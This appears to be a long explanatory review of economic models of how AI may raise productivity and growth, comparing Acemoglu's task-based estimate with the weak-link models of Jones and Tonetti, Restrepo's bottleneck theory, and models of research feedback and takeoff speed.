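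Acemoglu argued to Lichtenberg that automation brings huge gains only if machines are far cheaper or better than people across a wide range of work. He said this would take something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is evidence against a strict version of this claim. They forecast a gain of 0.68 points a year, ten times his figure, from tools no more advanced than those of 2023, though that gain is well short of huge. His doubt that results from easy tasks carry over to hard ones is better supported, because researchers have tested AI mostly on tasks with a clear right answer.

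The aggregate data are inconclusive. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI, while Imas (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*) interprets the upward revision of early 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford still argues for much larger gains than Acemoglu does (Fortune, August 2026).

### Where the theorem stops

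Hulten's theorem is a first-order result that uses a task's current share of GDP. That share is accurate enough for small changes, but when a task becomes much cheaper, its share rises or falls depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The cost-share formula s = ω · (c/P)^(1−σ) gives the size of the movement. If a task becomes 1 percent more efficient, its cost c falls by 1 percent and the overall cost of output P falls by s percent. The ratio c/P therefore falls by (1−s) percent, and the share changes by (σ−1)(1−s) percent of itself. For a larger change, a good weight is the average of the share before and after. With x for the logarithm of the efficiency gain, this gives:

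log Y ≈ s · x + ½ · s(1−s)(σ−1) · x²

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. Baqaee and Farhi derive the second for the case in which workers can move freely between tasks. It is zero when σ is 1, negative when tasks are complements and positive when they are substitutes. The ratio of the second term to the first is ½(1−s)(σ−1)x, so the second term becomes larger relative to the first as the saving grows.

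The table uses the full CES function to show the effect for tasks that make up 20 percent of costs.

| Efficiency of the affected tasks | Output gain at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent higher | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 40 percent higher | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Doubled | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Ten times as high | 34% | 58% | 180% |

σ barely matters for savings like those in the early AI experiments, but for a tenfold speed-up it matters more than anything else in the calculation. The second-order formula is also inaccurate for a speed-up that large. At σ = 0.5 it gives 28 percent instead of the true 34, so a forecaster who expects very large savings needs to use the whole production function.

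Many forecasters apply the first-order formula to large changes anyway, and the way they express the saving then fixes σ without any discussion. Take the last row of the table, where AI makes 20 percent of the economy's tasks ten times as efficient:

- The cost of those tasks falls by 90 percent, and 20 percent of 90 percent is a saving of 18 percent. This is correct if firms keep using tasks in the same proportions, which means σ = 0. Output can then rise by 22 percent.
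- The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, and 20 percent of 2.3 is 0.46, which corresponds to a gain of 58 percent. This is correct if cost shares never change, which means σ = 1.
- Efficiency rises by 900 percent, and 20 percent of that is 180 percent. This is correct if σ = 2.

Economists usually measure changes in logarithms because log changes add up neatly over time. Using them for a large change means assuming a Cobb-Douglas economy. Baqaee and Farhi show that this is the special case in which Hulten's formula holds for changes of any size and the way tasks fit together doesn't affect the total.

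With Acemoglu's inputs, ignoring substitution between tasks makes little difference. Raising the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 0.5 to 2 increases his ten-year productivity gain only from 0.56 to 0.66 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the cost of each affected piece of work falls by about 55 percent. Even there, the MIT Stone Center finds that multiplying the inputs gives a six-year gain of 14.4 percent, against 13.4 percent from the full model. But substitution can matter even when AI affects a small share of tasks, if the savings are large enough. With a tenfold speed-up of the labor in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of GDP, the gain would be 3.5 percent at σ = 0.5 and 22 percent at σ = 2.

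Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. Both therefore have the same importance under Hulten's theorem, although losing a large part of the electricity supply would do far more damage. When Baqaee and Farhi correct for how oil's share of spending changed as it became scarce during the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss of world output rises from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

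Complementarity reduces the gains from positive shocks, such as AI would be, and increases the losses from negative ones. Over the long run, sectors with slow productivity growth take up a larger share of spending, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift in spending reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

These figures also depend on whether workers can change jobs. If they cannot, the factor (σ−1) in the second-order term becomes (1−1/σ), which doubles the loss at σ = 0.5. In the tenfold example, the gain drops from 34 to 22 percent. A forecast for the next five years should probably be closer to the lower figure, since a paralegal needs time to retrain as a nurse.

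### What the method leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, starts from Acemoglu's own list of what AI can do. AI can automate tasks, help people do their existing tasks better, improve the machines that already do automated tasks, and create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two.

Hulten's theorem cannot value a new task, because something nobody does yet has a zero share of GDP. Acemoglu responds in his 2025 article that some new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Such work can add to GDP and still leave people worse off. In the interview with Lichtenberg, he called good new tasks the real route to AI that complements people, and mentioned how podcasts expanded the demand for news. But he doubts that companies are aiming for them. In Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), he argued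 that current incentives push AI toward automation instead. His forecast therefore includes a prediction about what AI companies will choose to build, which is not visible in the four inputs.

Leaving out improvements to machines in tasks already automated is probably a more serious omission. Acemoglu does so because he argues that generative AI mostly affects different tasks from the ones earlier machines took over. But capital's share of income is about 35 percent, so if AI made existing machines and software improve one percentage point a year faster, Hulten's theorem implies a gain of 0.35 points of TFP growth a year, five times Acemoglu's total. No one has shown that AI will do this, but it is plausible because software is the product AI is best at improving.

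Historical evidence partly supports this objection. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. In the sectors Jones and Tonetti study, the difference is at least 3 percentage points a year. If the tasks in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of GDP moved to machines at an even pace over ten years, and productivity on each then grew 3 points a year faster than before, the average task would have five years of this extra growth. TFP would rise by a further 0.7 percent or so, about as much as his whole forecast. This estimate is too high to the extent that AI only assists people with these tasks.

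The third gap is research. Acemoglu acknowledges that AI could change how science works, but he thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their 0.68 points, so they think the figure may be a lower bound. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, though they note that someone still has to make and test each material. They also distinguish cheaper production from more productive research. Cheaper production raises output once, and growth returns to its old rate when every firm has adopted AI. More productive research could raise the growth rate permanently, and it accounts for most of the growth in forecasts where AI automates its own development, such as the one by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

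## Growth models with bottleneck tasks

Some economists accept that AI may become extraordinarily capable but still expect economic growth to speed up only slowly. They treat tasks as complements, so the work AI cannot do limits the gains from the work it can. For example, software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and Charles Jones calculates that if AI gave everyone unlimited free software, the country would become only about 2 percent richer. Firms would have flawless programs for payroll, scheduling and design, but they would still need people to lay bricks, examine patients and negotiate with suppliers.

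The 2 percent share is probably too low, because it covers companies that publish software but leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Even at a share of 5 percent, the same calculation gives a gain of about 5 percent, which is small for a technology that has become free.

Jones calls a bottleneck a "weak link", a term with roots in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of economic development on the idea that one faulty part can ruin a whole product. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's published article, also mentions weak links other than people, namely land, natural resources and the slow pace of organizational and political change.

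### The ceiling on output

Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula behind the software example. Take all the tasks that receive a share s of GDP today, and suppose that machines can suddenly do them in unlimited amounts at no cost. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises to 1/(1−s) times its old level. Output doubles if the free tasks make up half of GDP, rises 10-fold if they make up 90 percent, and rises 100-fold if they make up 99 percent.

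The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. Programmers whose work has become free do not retrain as nurses, so the economy produces as much nursing as before. If all the workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks, those tasks would expand too, and the exponent would be 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0, where tasks must be done in fixed proportion, output could then grow by at most a factor of 1/(1−s). This is why the office worker whose drafting takes no time, but who still has to attend meetings, could at most double output.

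| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 720 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, based mainly on studies of substitution between capital and labor. Their most ambitious one-off example is an AI that does all cognitive work for free. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so work that accounts for a third of GDP becomes free. Output rises by just under a fifth.

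Barnett's function gives about the same gain with a remote-work share of 34 percent and σ = 0.3, if no displaced workers move to other work. Barnett gets a tenfold increase by setting σ at 10.

The gain also depends on what workers are assumed to do. If everyone whose cognitive work became free found a job in the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80 percent instead of a fifth. The lower figure is a reasonable guide to the first few years after such a change but is too low for the following decades.

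In every column of the table, most of the gain comes at the end. At σ = 0.5 with no workers moving, freeing the first half of the economy doubles output. Going from 98 to 99 percent also doubles it, because the part that still limits output shrinks from 2 percent to 1. Output at 90 percent is only a tenth of output at 99 percent. AI could therefore take over most of today's work before GDP rises by anything close to the eventual gain, and small effects in the early years would not rule out very large ones later.

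Harm can arrive much faster. Jones points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can be very costly. His example is someone using a superhuman programming AI to attack the financial system.

### Why switching to a machine saves nothing at first

The formula does not explain which tasks machines take over, or when. For that, Jones and Tonetti use a task-based model with two equations. The first combines the output of all tasks into total output:

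Y = Z · [α₁ · Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ · Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the output of the first task, α₁ is its weight, and Z covers anything that raises output whoever does the work, such as better product quality. The second equation describes a single task i:

Yᵢ = (output per machine) · Kᵢ + (output per worker) · Lᵢ

Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes. A payroll calculation is equally useful whether a clerk or a computer did it, but extra payroll calculations cannot make up for missing deliveries. Firms switch to a machine when renting it costs less per unit of output than paying a worker.

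The switch itself therefore saves nothing. Suppose a clerk prepares a payroll for $10. A machine could do it for $12, and machines get 5 percent cheaper each year. The firm keeps the clerk for about three and a half years, until the machine also costs $10, and then switches. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the payroll for $6. The firm now saves $4 because the machine has improved, or more if wages have also gone up.

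The share of past growth attributed to automation then depends on how many years of later improvement are counted as part of it. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google, for example, contributed almost nothing to growth in their first year but an enormous amount since.

This argument holds only if machines become cheaper gradually. If an AI system arrives that can do the $10 payroll for 10 cents, the firm saves $9.90 on the first day. Jones and Tonetti mention that firms can get such a sudden gain when automation is not smooth, but they leave it out of their accounting for the whole economy. That omission is probably acceptable for tractors and machine tools, which spread over decades. It may not be for AI if a new model can suddenly do many tasks at a small fraction of the cost of a worker.

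### Measuring past automation

If switching adds nothing, productivity growth can be split into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline includes everything that raises output on all tasks, namely people getting better at their work and the gains in Z. The second part is the extra boost on tasks that machines already perform. Official statistics do not show how fast machines or workers improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti work it out indirectly. For the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, the calculation has four steps:

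1. Official data give TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year and a capital share of 35 percent. They also give 2.3 percent a year for growth in the effective productivity of labor, which is output per hour adjusted for changes in labor's share of income.
2. Automation explains part of that 2.3 percent. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain, and the extra labor per task is valuable because the tasks are complements. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which at σ = 0.3 adds 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points.
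3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year.
4. TFP growth was about 1.3 points higher than the baseline. Only tasks done by machines can account for the difference, and they make up 35 percent of the economy, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers.

In the five individual industries they study, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

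The baseline can be roughly zero even if workers have improved since 1950 because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, the official figures already remove the effect of better education. They also doubt that today's college graduates would be much better than 1950 graduates at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, like long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. Firms should then use machines first where people are slow and expensive. If firms had automated tasks that needed little labor, the effect in step 2 would be smaller, and so would the gap between machines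 and workers.

The 1.7 percent in step 2 comes from ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to study the history of each industry, but used the chatbot's Deep Research tool instead. They had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks per industry, such as engine assembly in car manufacturing, including only tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They had it estimate how far each task was automated in each decade, and averaged the answers. According to these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

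The January 2026 draft called its reliance on ChatGPT the key weak link in the results, and the robustness checks in the March version support this. If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between how fast machines and workers improve in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An overestimate would not be surprising, because published histories probably describe new machines in more detail than work that was still done by hand. The finding that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than workers is therefore much less certain than the official statistics used in the rest of the calculation.

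Jones and Tonetti then estimate that the United States would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at the same pace. Without new tasks to automate, machines would have received a shrinking share of spending as they got cheaper, so their improvement would have added less and less to TFP growth. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent.

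The 87 percent figure depends on σ. It falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The comparison also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, when they would presumably have shifted their efforts, so the figure is more a breakdown of past growth than an estimate of what would have happened.

### Two simulations of the future

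US growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones considers it possible that these inventions were what kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will simply be the next one. The simulations by Jones and Tonetti are more optimistic. They add research to the model, so that automation feeds on itself:

1. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas.
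2. Ideas make machines much better and workers slightly better, by 0.5 percent a year.
3. As machines become cheaper compared with wages, firms give them more tasks.
4. Output rises, which pays for more research.

New ideas also become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, which slows the loop. In the simulations, workers can move freely between tasks, so the low ceiling from the free software example does not apply.

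The first simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent of them to people. Much later, growth explodes under full automation but falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if people keep 3 percent of tasks.

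In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

This second path is slow only compared with the most extreme forecasts. Its 10 percent growth in 2040 is at the lower end of the range Dario Amodei has mentioned. Its dates are also too early if the economy has not yet started to behave like the computer industry. The simulation begins around 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

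Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a single number. When the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if the number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. They approximate it as:

(workers' improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ output growth

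For the computer industry this comes to about 2. For private business it is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1, and the exact calculation gives 0.95. At 0.95, growth would rise very slowly toward 19 percent a year. The approximate figure would exceed 1 if the automation rate were 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and it would be 1.3 if σ were 0.5. It is therefore unclear from the model whether growth would explode in the distant future if past patterns continued. The prediction of a slow start is more reliable, because being slightly above or below 1 makes little difference for many decades.

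The estimates have changed with each version. In the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, machines improved at least 5 points faster than people and incomes in 2060 were 19 percent above trend. In the March draft, those figures were 3 points and 13 percent. In Jones's slides from May, incomes in 2060 were 15 percent above trend, and growth in the computer scenario was 13 percent in 2040. The choice of scenario affects the results far more than these revisions do.

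### Objections to the model

Many people in AI find forecasts like these hard to believe. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. More specific criticisms concern Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about tasks and research.

These models keep the list of tasks fixed, which leaves out one of the usual ways around a bottleneck. A new product can make a task unnecessary before any machine can do it. Streaming, for example, replaced video rental stores, so nobody built a machine to replace the clerk. Jones and Tonetti would count streaming as a better procedure for an old task, getting films to viewers, so their model can capture this kind of gain if the tasks are defined broadly enough.

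They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks. They found it much more complicated, and it made many of the same predictions. Since new tasks can also add weak links, it is not obvious that the fixed list of tasks makes the forecast too low.

Treating research as a single stock of ideas is harder to defend. In the simulations, every new idea improves machines by the same percentage on all tasks, so progress in chip design helps a robot that changes bedsheets as much as a data center. Research also uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it is automated at the same pace. But AI is likely to take over software research well before construction or nursing, so the feedback loop might start earlier than in the simulations.

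Research also has bottlenecks, however. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, reports Benjamin Jones's argument that research steps that are hard to improve will limit AI's effect on new ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues instead model research as a network of fields, and find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

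Innovation in the model also cannot target the tasks that hold the economy back. In reality, as a human task takes up more spending, the reward for automating it grows. If nursing made up a third of GDP, investors would put enormous sums into machines that help with it. This incentive should matter most near the end of automation, when few weak links remain and most of the gain arrives.

Past data partly answer this point. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, yet ChatGPT's estimates put the automation rate in private business close to 2 percent a year since 1950, with a slight slowdown since 2000. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has been in development for more than 20 years since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles, even though driving was among the most obvious and best-funded bottlenecks.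 But the past is a less reliable guide if AI systems do much of the inventing.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) accepts most of the model but disputes the pace of automation. It argues that AI broke the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

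The evidence for this timetable is much stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies partly on a graph from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The graph shows AI completing increasingly long tasks, but these are largely software-related. The post extends the trend to robots. Software progress alone does not justify this, but the post also cites recent work on robot dexterity.

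Bayesian Investor is only partly right to argue further that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. If energy became the bottleneck, σ would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. But if machines could do all human work by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's simulations would be far too slow, whatever the value of σ between today's tasks.

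## Models in which automation outruns the bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some essential tasks for decades, and in their simulations those tasks hold growth back the whole time. Other economists also treat tasks as complements but assume machines will take over the last human tasks sooner. In these models a bottleneck slows growth only until machines can do the task, so the forecast depends mostly on how fast automation spreads.

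### Why firms eventually automate every bottleneck

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, physical work included, for some finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power grows without limit. He then divides work into two kinds:

- Bottleneck work is work that must expand if output is to keep growing, or else become infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure.
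- Supplementary work can stay the same size while output grows without limit, and its value stays bounded too. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

This definition of a bottleneck is much wider than Charles Jones's "weak link", which requires σ between tasks to be below 1. In a CES function, every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, even at σ = 10, because the value of a fixed amount of any task keeps rising as output grows, though very slowly when σ is high.

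Restrepo's main result is that firms end up automating all bottleneck work. The argument has four steps:

1. The economy could always divide its computing power evenly among all kinds of work. With constant returns to scale, output would then grow at least in proportion to computing power, so it can grow without limit.
2. Suppose firms left one kind of bottleneck work entirely to people. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work could not keep growing, and its value would have to rise without limit.
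3. A machine can do the same work with a fixed amount of computing power, and a unit of computing power does not become more valuable as it becomes more plentiful.
4. At some point the work is therefore worth more than the computing power it would use, and firms automate it.

Suppose a nurse's night shift costs $400 and a machine could do it equally well for $10,000. No hospital would buy the machine today. But if AI made most other things cheap, patients could afford to pay far more for nursing, and nurses' pay would climb. Once a shift cost more than $10,000, hospitals would switch to the machine.

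Restrepo shows that when machines can do all bottleneck work, the contributions of people and computing power to output add together instead of multiplying, with each person's work measured by the computing power it saves. This is essentially the perfect-substitutes function Y = AK + BL, and output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

That rate could be very high. Restrepo reports that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. But Restrepo counts energy as part of computing power where the work is physical, and energy supply has never grown anywhere near that fast. The historical growth rate of computing capacity is therefore a poor forecast of output growth, even if the rest of the model is right.

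Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of timing. He puts current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much capacity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, capacity would match all human brains between about 2035 and 2040. With Barnett's figure of 10^14 operations a second for a digital worker, it would happen around 2030. Both estimates assume that software that can do all the work will exist by then.

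The model also covers research. Suppose each 1 percent of extra knowledge makes it β percent harder to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. If AI can do all research tasks, output eventually grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power, or 1.5 times as fast if β is 2. Growth is faster than without AI research, but it does not keep accelerating, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If a richer economy could buy more chips, growth might keep accelerating.

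### Doubts about the end state

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of the theory but argue that it need not assume that AI can do everything. Fans will probably not pay to watch machines play football, but output can still grow without limit as long as AI can do enough other work and the value of human sport stays bounded.

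They are less comfortable with constant returns to scale. Doubling people and computing power doubles output only if nothing else is scarce, and AI cannot manufacture rare earth minerals. As people get richer, they also spend a growing share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment, some of which may depend on human contact. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of scarce resources such as land and energy. That is plausible for energy but much less so for land.

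The growth of computing power may also slow. Thompson and colleagues show that the performance of ordinary microprocessors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, and better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. If both stopped improving, more computing power would cost more money, and many technically possible uses of AI would never pay for themselves.

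For this reason, Thompson and colleagues expect that the transition may be slow. They cite Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is compatible with Aghion and Bunel's figure of about 80 percent of exposed tasks within a decade if the remaining fifth is much more expensive to automate. In a model with complementary tasks, that fifth would determine how fast the economy grows.

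Restrepo's theory describes the long-run outcome but provides little information about how fast the economy reaches it. It distinguishes two ways of getting there. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate tasks gradually, as the cost of automating each one falls below the value of the work. If the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as a system can do it, so output and wages can jump.

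### Research fields that speed one another up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy that can spend its output on more computing power and more research, which Restrepo's model does not allow. They divide research into fields, such as software and chip design, and allow progress in one field to speed up work in the others. For example, better chips let an AI lab run more experiments, and better AI software can help engineers design chips.

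*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition for accelerating growth in this kind of model. For every pair of fields, a matrix shows how much faster the first would progress if the technology in the second were 1 percent better. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the fields reinforce one another overall, must be greater than 1.

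A case with two fields shows how this works. Suppose better software and better chips both make AI researchers more productive, research budgets stay the same, and σ between research tasks is 1. The condition then simplifies to:

(software's return to research × its automated share) + (chips' return to research × their automated share) > 1

A field's return to research is the percentage by which its technology eventually improves if research input rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this is about 1 for AI software. Full automation of software research would therefore contribute 1 × 1 = 1, which is the boundary between accelerating growth and slowing progress. If the return in chip design were 3, automating 5 percent of chip research would add 0.15, and growth would keep accelerating because the total would be 1.15. If software's return were instead 0.8, with the same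 chip automation, the total would be 0.95 and progress would gradually slow.

This arithmetic helps explain why a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it does not predict when a singularity would occur. The economy would also need to be close to the boundary already for 5 percent to be enough.

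Bottlenecks affect the feedback loop through the automated share. At σ = 1, machines always account for 5 percent of spending in a field that is 5 percent automated, however cheap they become. At σ = 0.5, their share of spending shrinks as they improve. Once machines were 100 times as productive, their share would be about 0.5 percent, and the contribution of chip design in the example would fall from 0.15 to less than 0.02. A feedback loop that starts out strong enough can therefore weaken as it runs.

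For growth to explode anyway, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find it can, automation must advance fast enough to offset this effect. The CES function gives a sense of the speed required. When machines are already extremely productive, the remaining human tasks determine how much research gets done, and total research effort is proportional to:

(1 ÷ share of tasks people still do)^(1/(1−σ))

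For research effort to double every year, the share of tasks people still do would have to fall by 29 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and by 38 percent a year at σ = 0.3. If people did half of all research tasks at the start, they would do less than 2 percent after ten years at σ = 0.5. For growth to keep accelerating, the human share would have to fall by a larger percentage each year.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over only about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in US private business each year. The two sides therefore differ by a factor of 17 or more on the pace of automation, but disagree much less about the mathematics. The historical rate is a weak guide to software research, where one new AI system can take over many tasks at once, but a better guide to construction or nursing, where each machine has to be designed, built and installed.

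### How σ changed an early takeoff forecast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, presented an influential earlier model of the same problem. It estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do 100 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the central estimate was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year.

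In Davidson's model, AI ability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including tasks in software and hardware research, which increases effective compute further. Davidson used CES functions for both research and GDP, with tasks as complements, and this made takeoff slower than with σ = 1.

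The table shows why. It assumes that machines are 1,000 times as productive per dollar as people at automated tasks, and that people and budgets can move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of research tasks automated | Speed of research at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 3.8 times | 32 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 20 times | 250 times |
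| 95% | 59 times | 160 times | 710 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

At σ = 1, AI that can do half of all research tasks already speeds up its own development enormously, so the other half follows soon. At σ = 0.5, the same AI speeds up research by less than a factor of four, and most of the acceleration comes after AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. The value of σ has no effect on the last row, but it changes how long the economy takes to get there and how much warning people have before the fastest growth.

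Davidson chose parameters that made GDP much harder to speed up than research, reasoning that billions of copies of the smartest minds, running at 100 times human speed, could greatly accelerate research but do much less to provide goods and services using existing technology. This is a judgment about an imaginary case, not an estimate from data. The model also moves workers to new tasks immediately, which Davidson acknowledged makes takeoff look faster than it would be. Davidson expected this to matter more for the general economy than for AI research, where AI would probably take over parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

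### Bottlenecks inside research

All of these models rely on AI speeding up research, but research consists of tasks too. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the weak-link argument to a single laboratory or field. It measures complementarity between research tasks with a parameter θ, and its main example, θ = −1, is equivalent to σ = 0.5.

About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labor. If every machine that researchers use today became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of (1 ÷ 2/3)², or 2.25. But much of this spending is on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, infinitely capable AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

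AI speeds up research far more when it also takes over tasks from human researchers. With infinitely productive machines and σ = 0.5, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress four times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as the threshold for transformative AI, since growth rose by a factor of 10 to 20 with the Industrial Revolution. Reaching that threshold requires automating about half of all human research tasks if the machines are infinitely productive, or about 80 percent if they are only ten times as productive as today's. If σ is 0.67 instead, automating 30 percent is enough with infinitely productive machines.

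These results show that AI achieves little by excelling at only a few tasks, as Charles Jones argues for the whole economy. But they also show that research could become ten times as fast while people still do almost half of what they do now. That speedup requires much less than full automation, and AI may achieve it much earlier in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, than in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments.

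The main evidence for σ = 0.5 comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median θ was about −1. The study measured how research teams' output varied with their members. It is good evidence that one strong researcher cannot fully make up for a weak one, but a machine that takes over data analysis may not combine with the rest of a team in the same way.

Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced thousands of times faster. This is a sign of bottlenecks, but it does not determine σ. If matrix inversion had accounted for 1 percent of the cost of research, making it a million times faster would have sped up research by only 15 percent even at σ = 1.

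He also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow fields hold back the whole economy even if AI accelerates research in many others. Suppose productivity grows 20 percent a year in industries that make up half of spending and 2 percent in the other half, with σ = 0.5 between them and workers free to move. Total output would grow by about 11 percent in the first year, but by less than 5 percent a year after two decades, because the fast industries would by then account for only a sixth of spending. The slow industries would be less of a constraint if AI eventually sped up research in them too.

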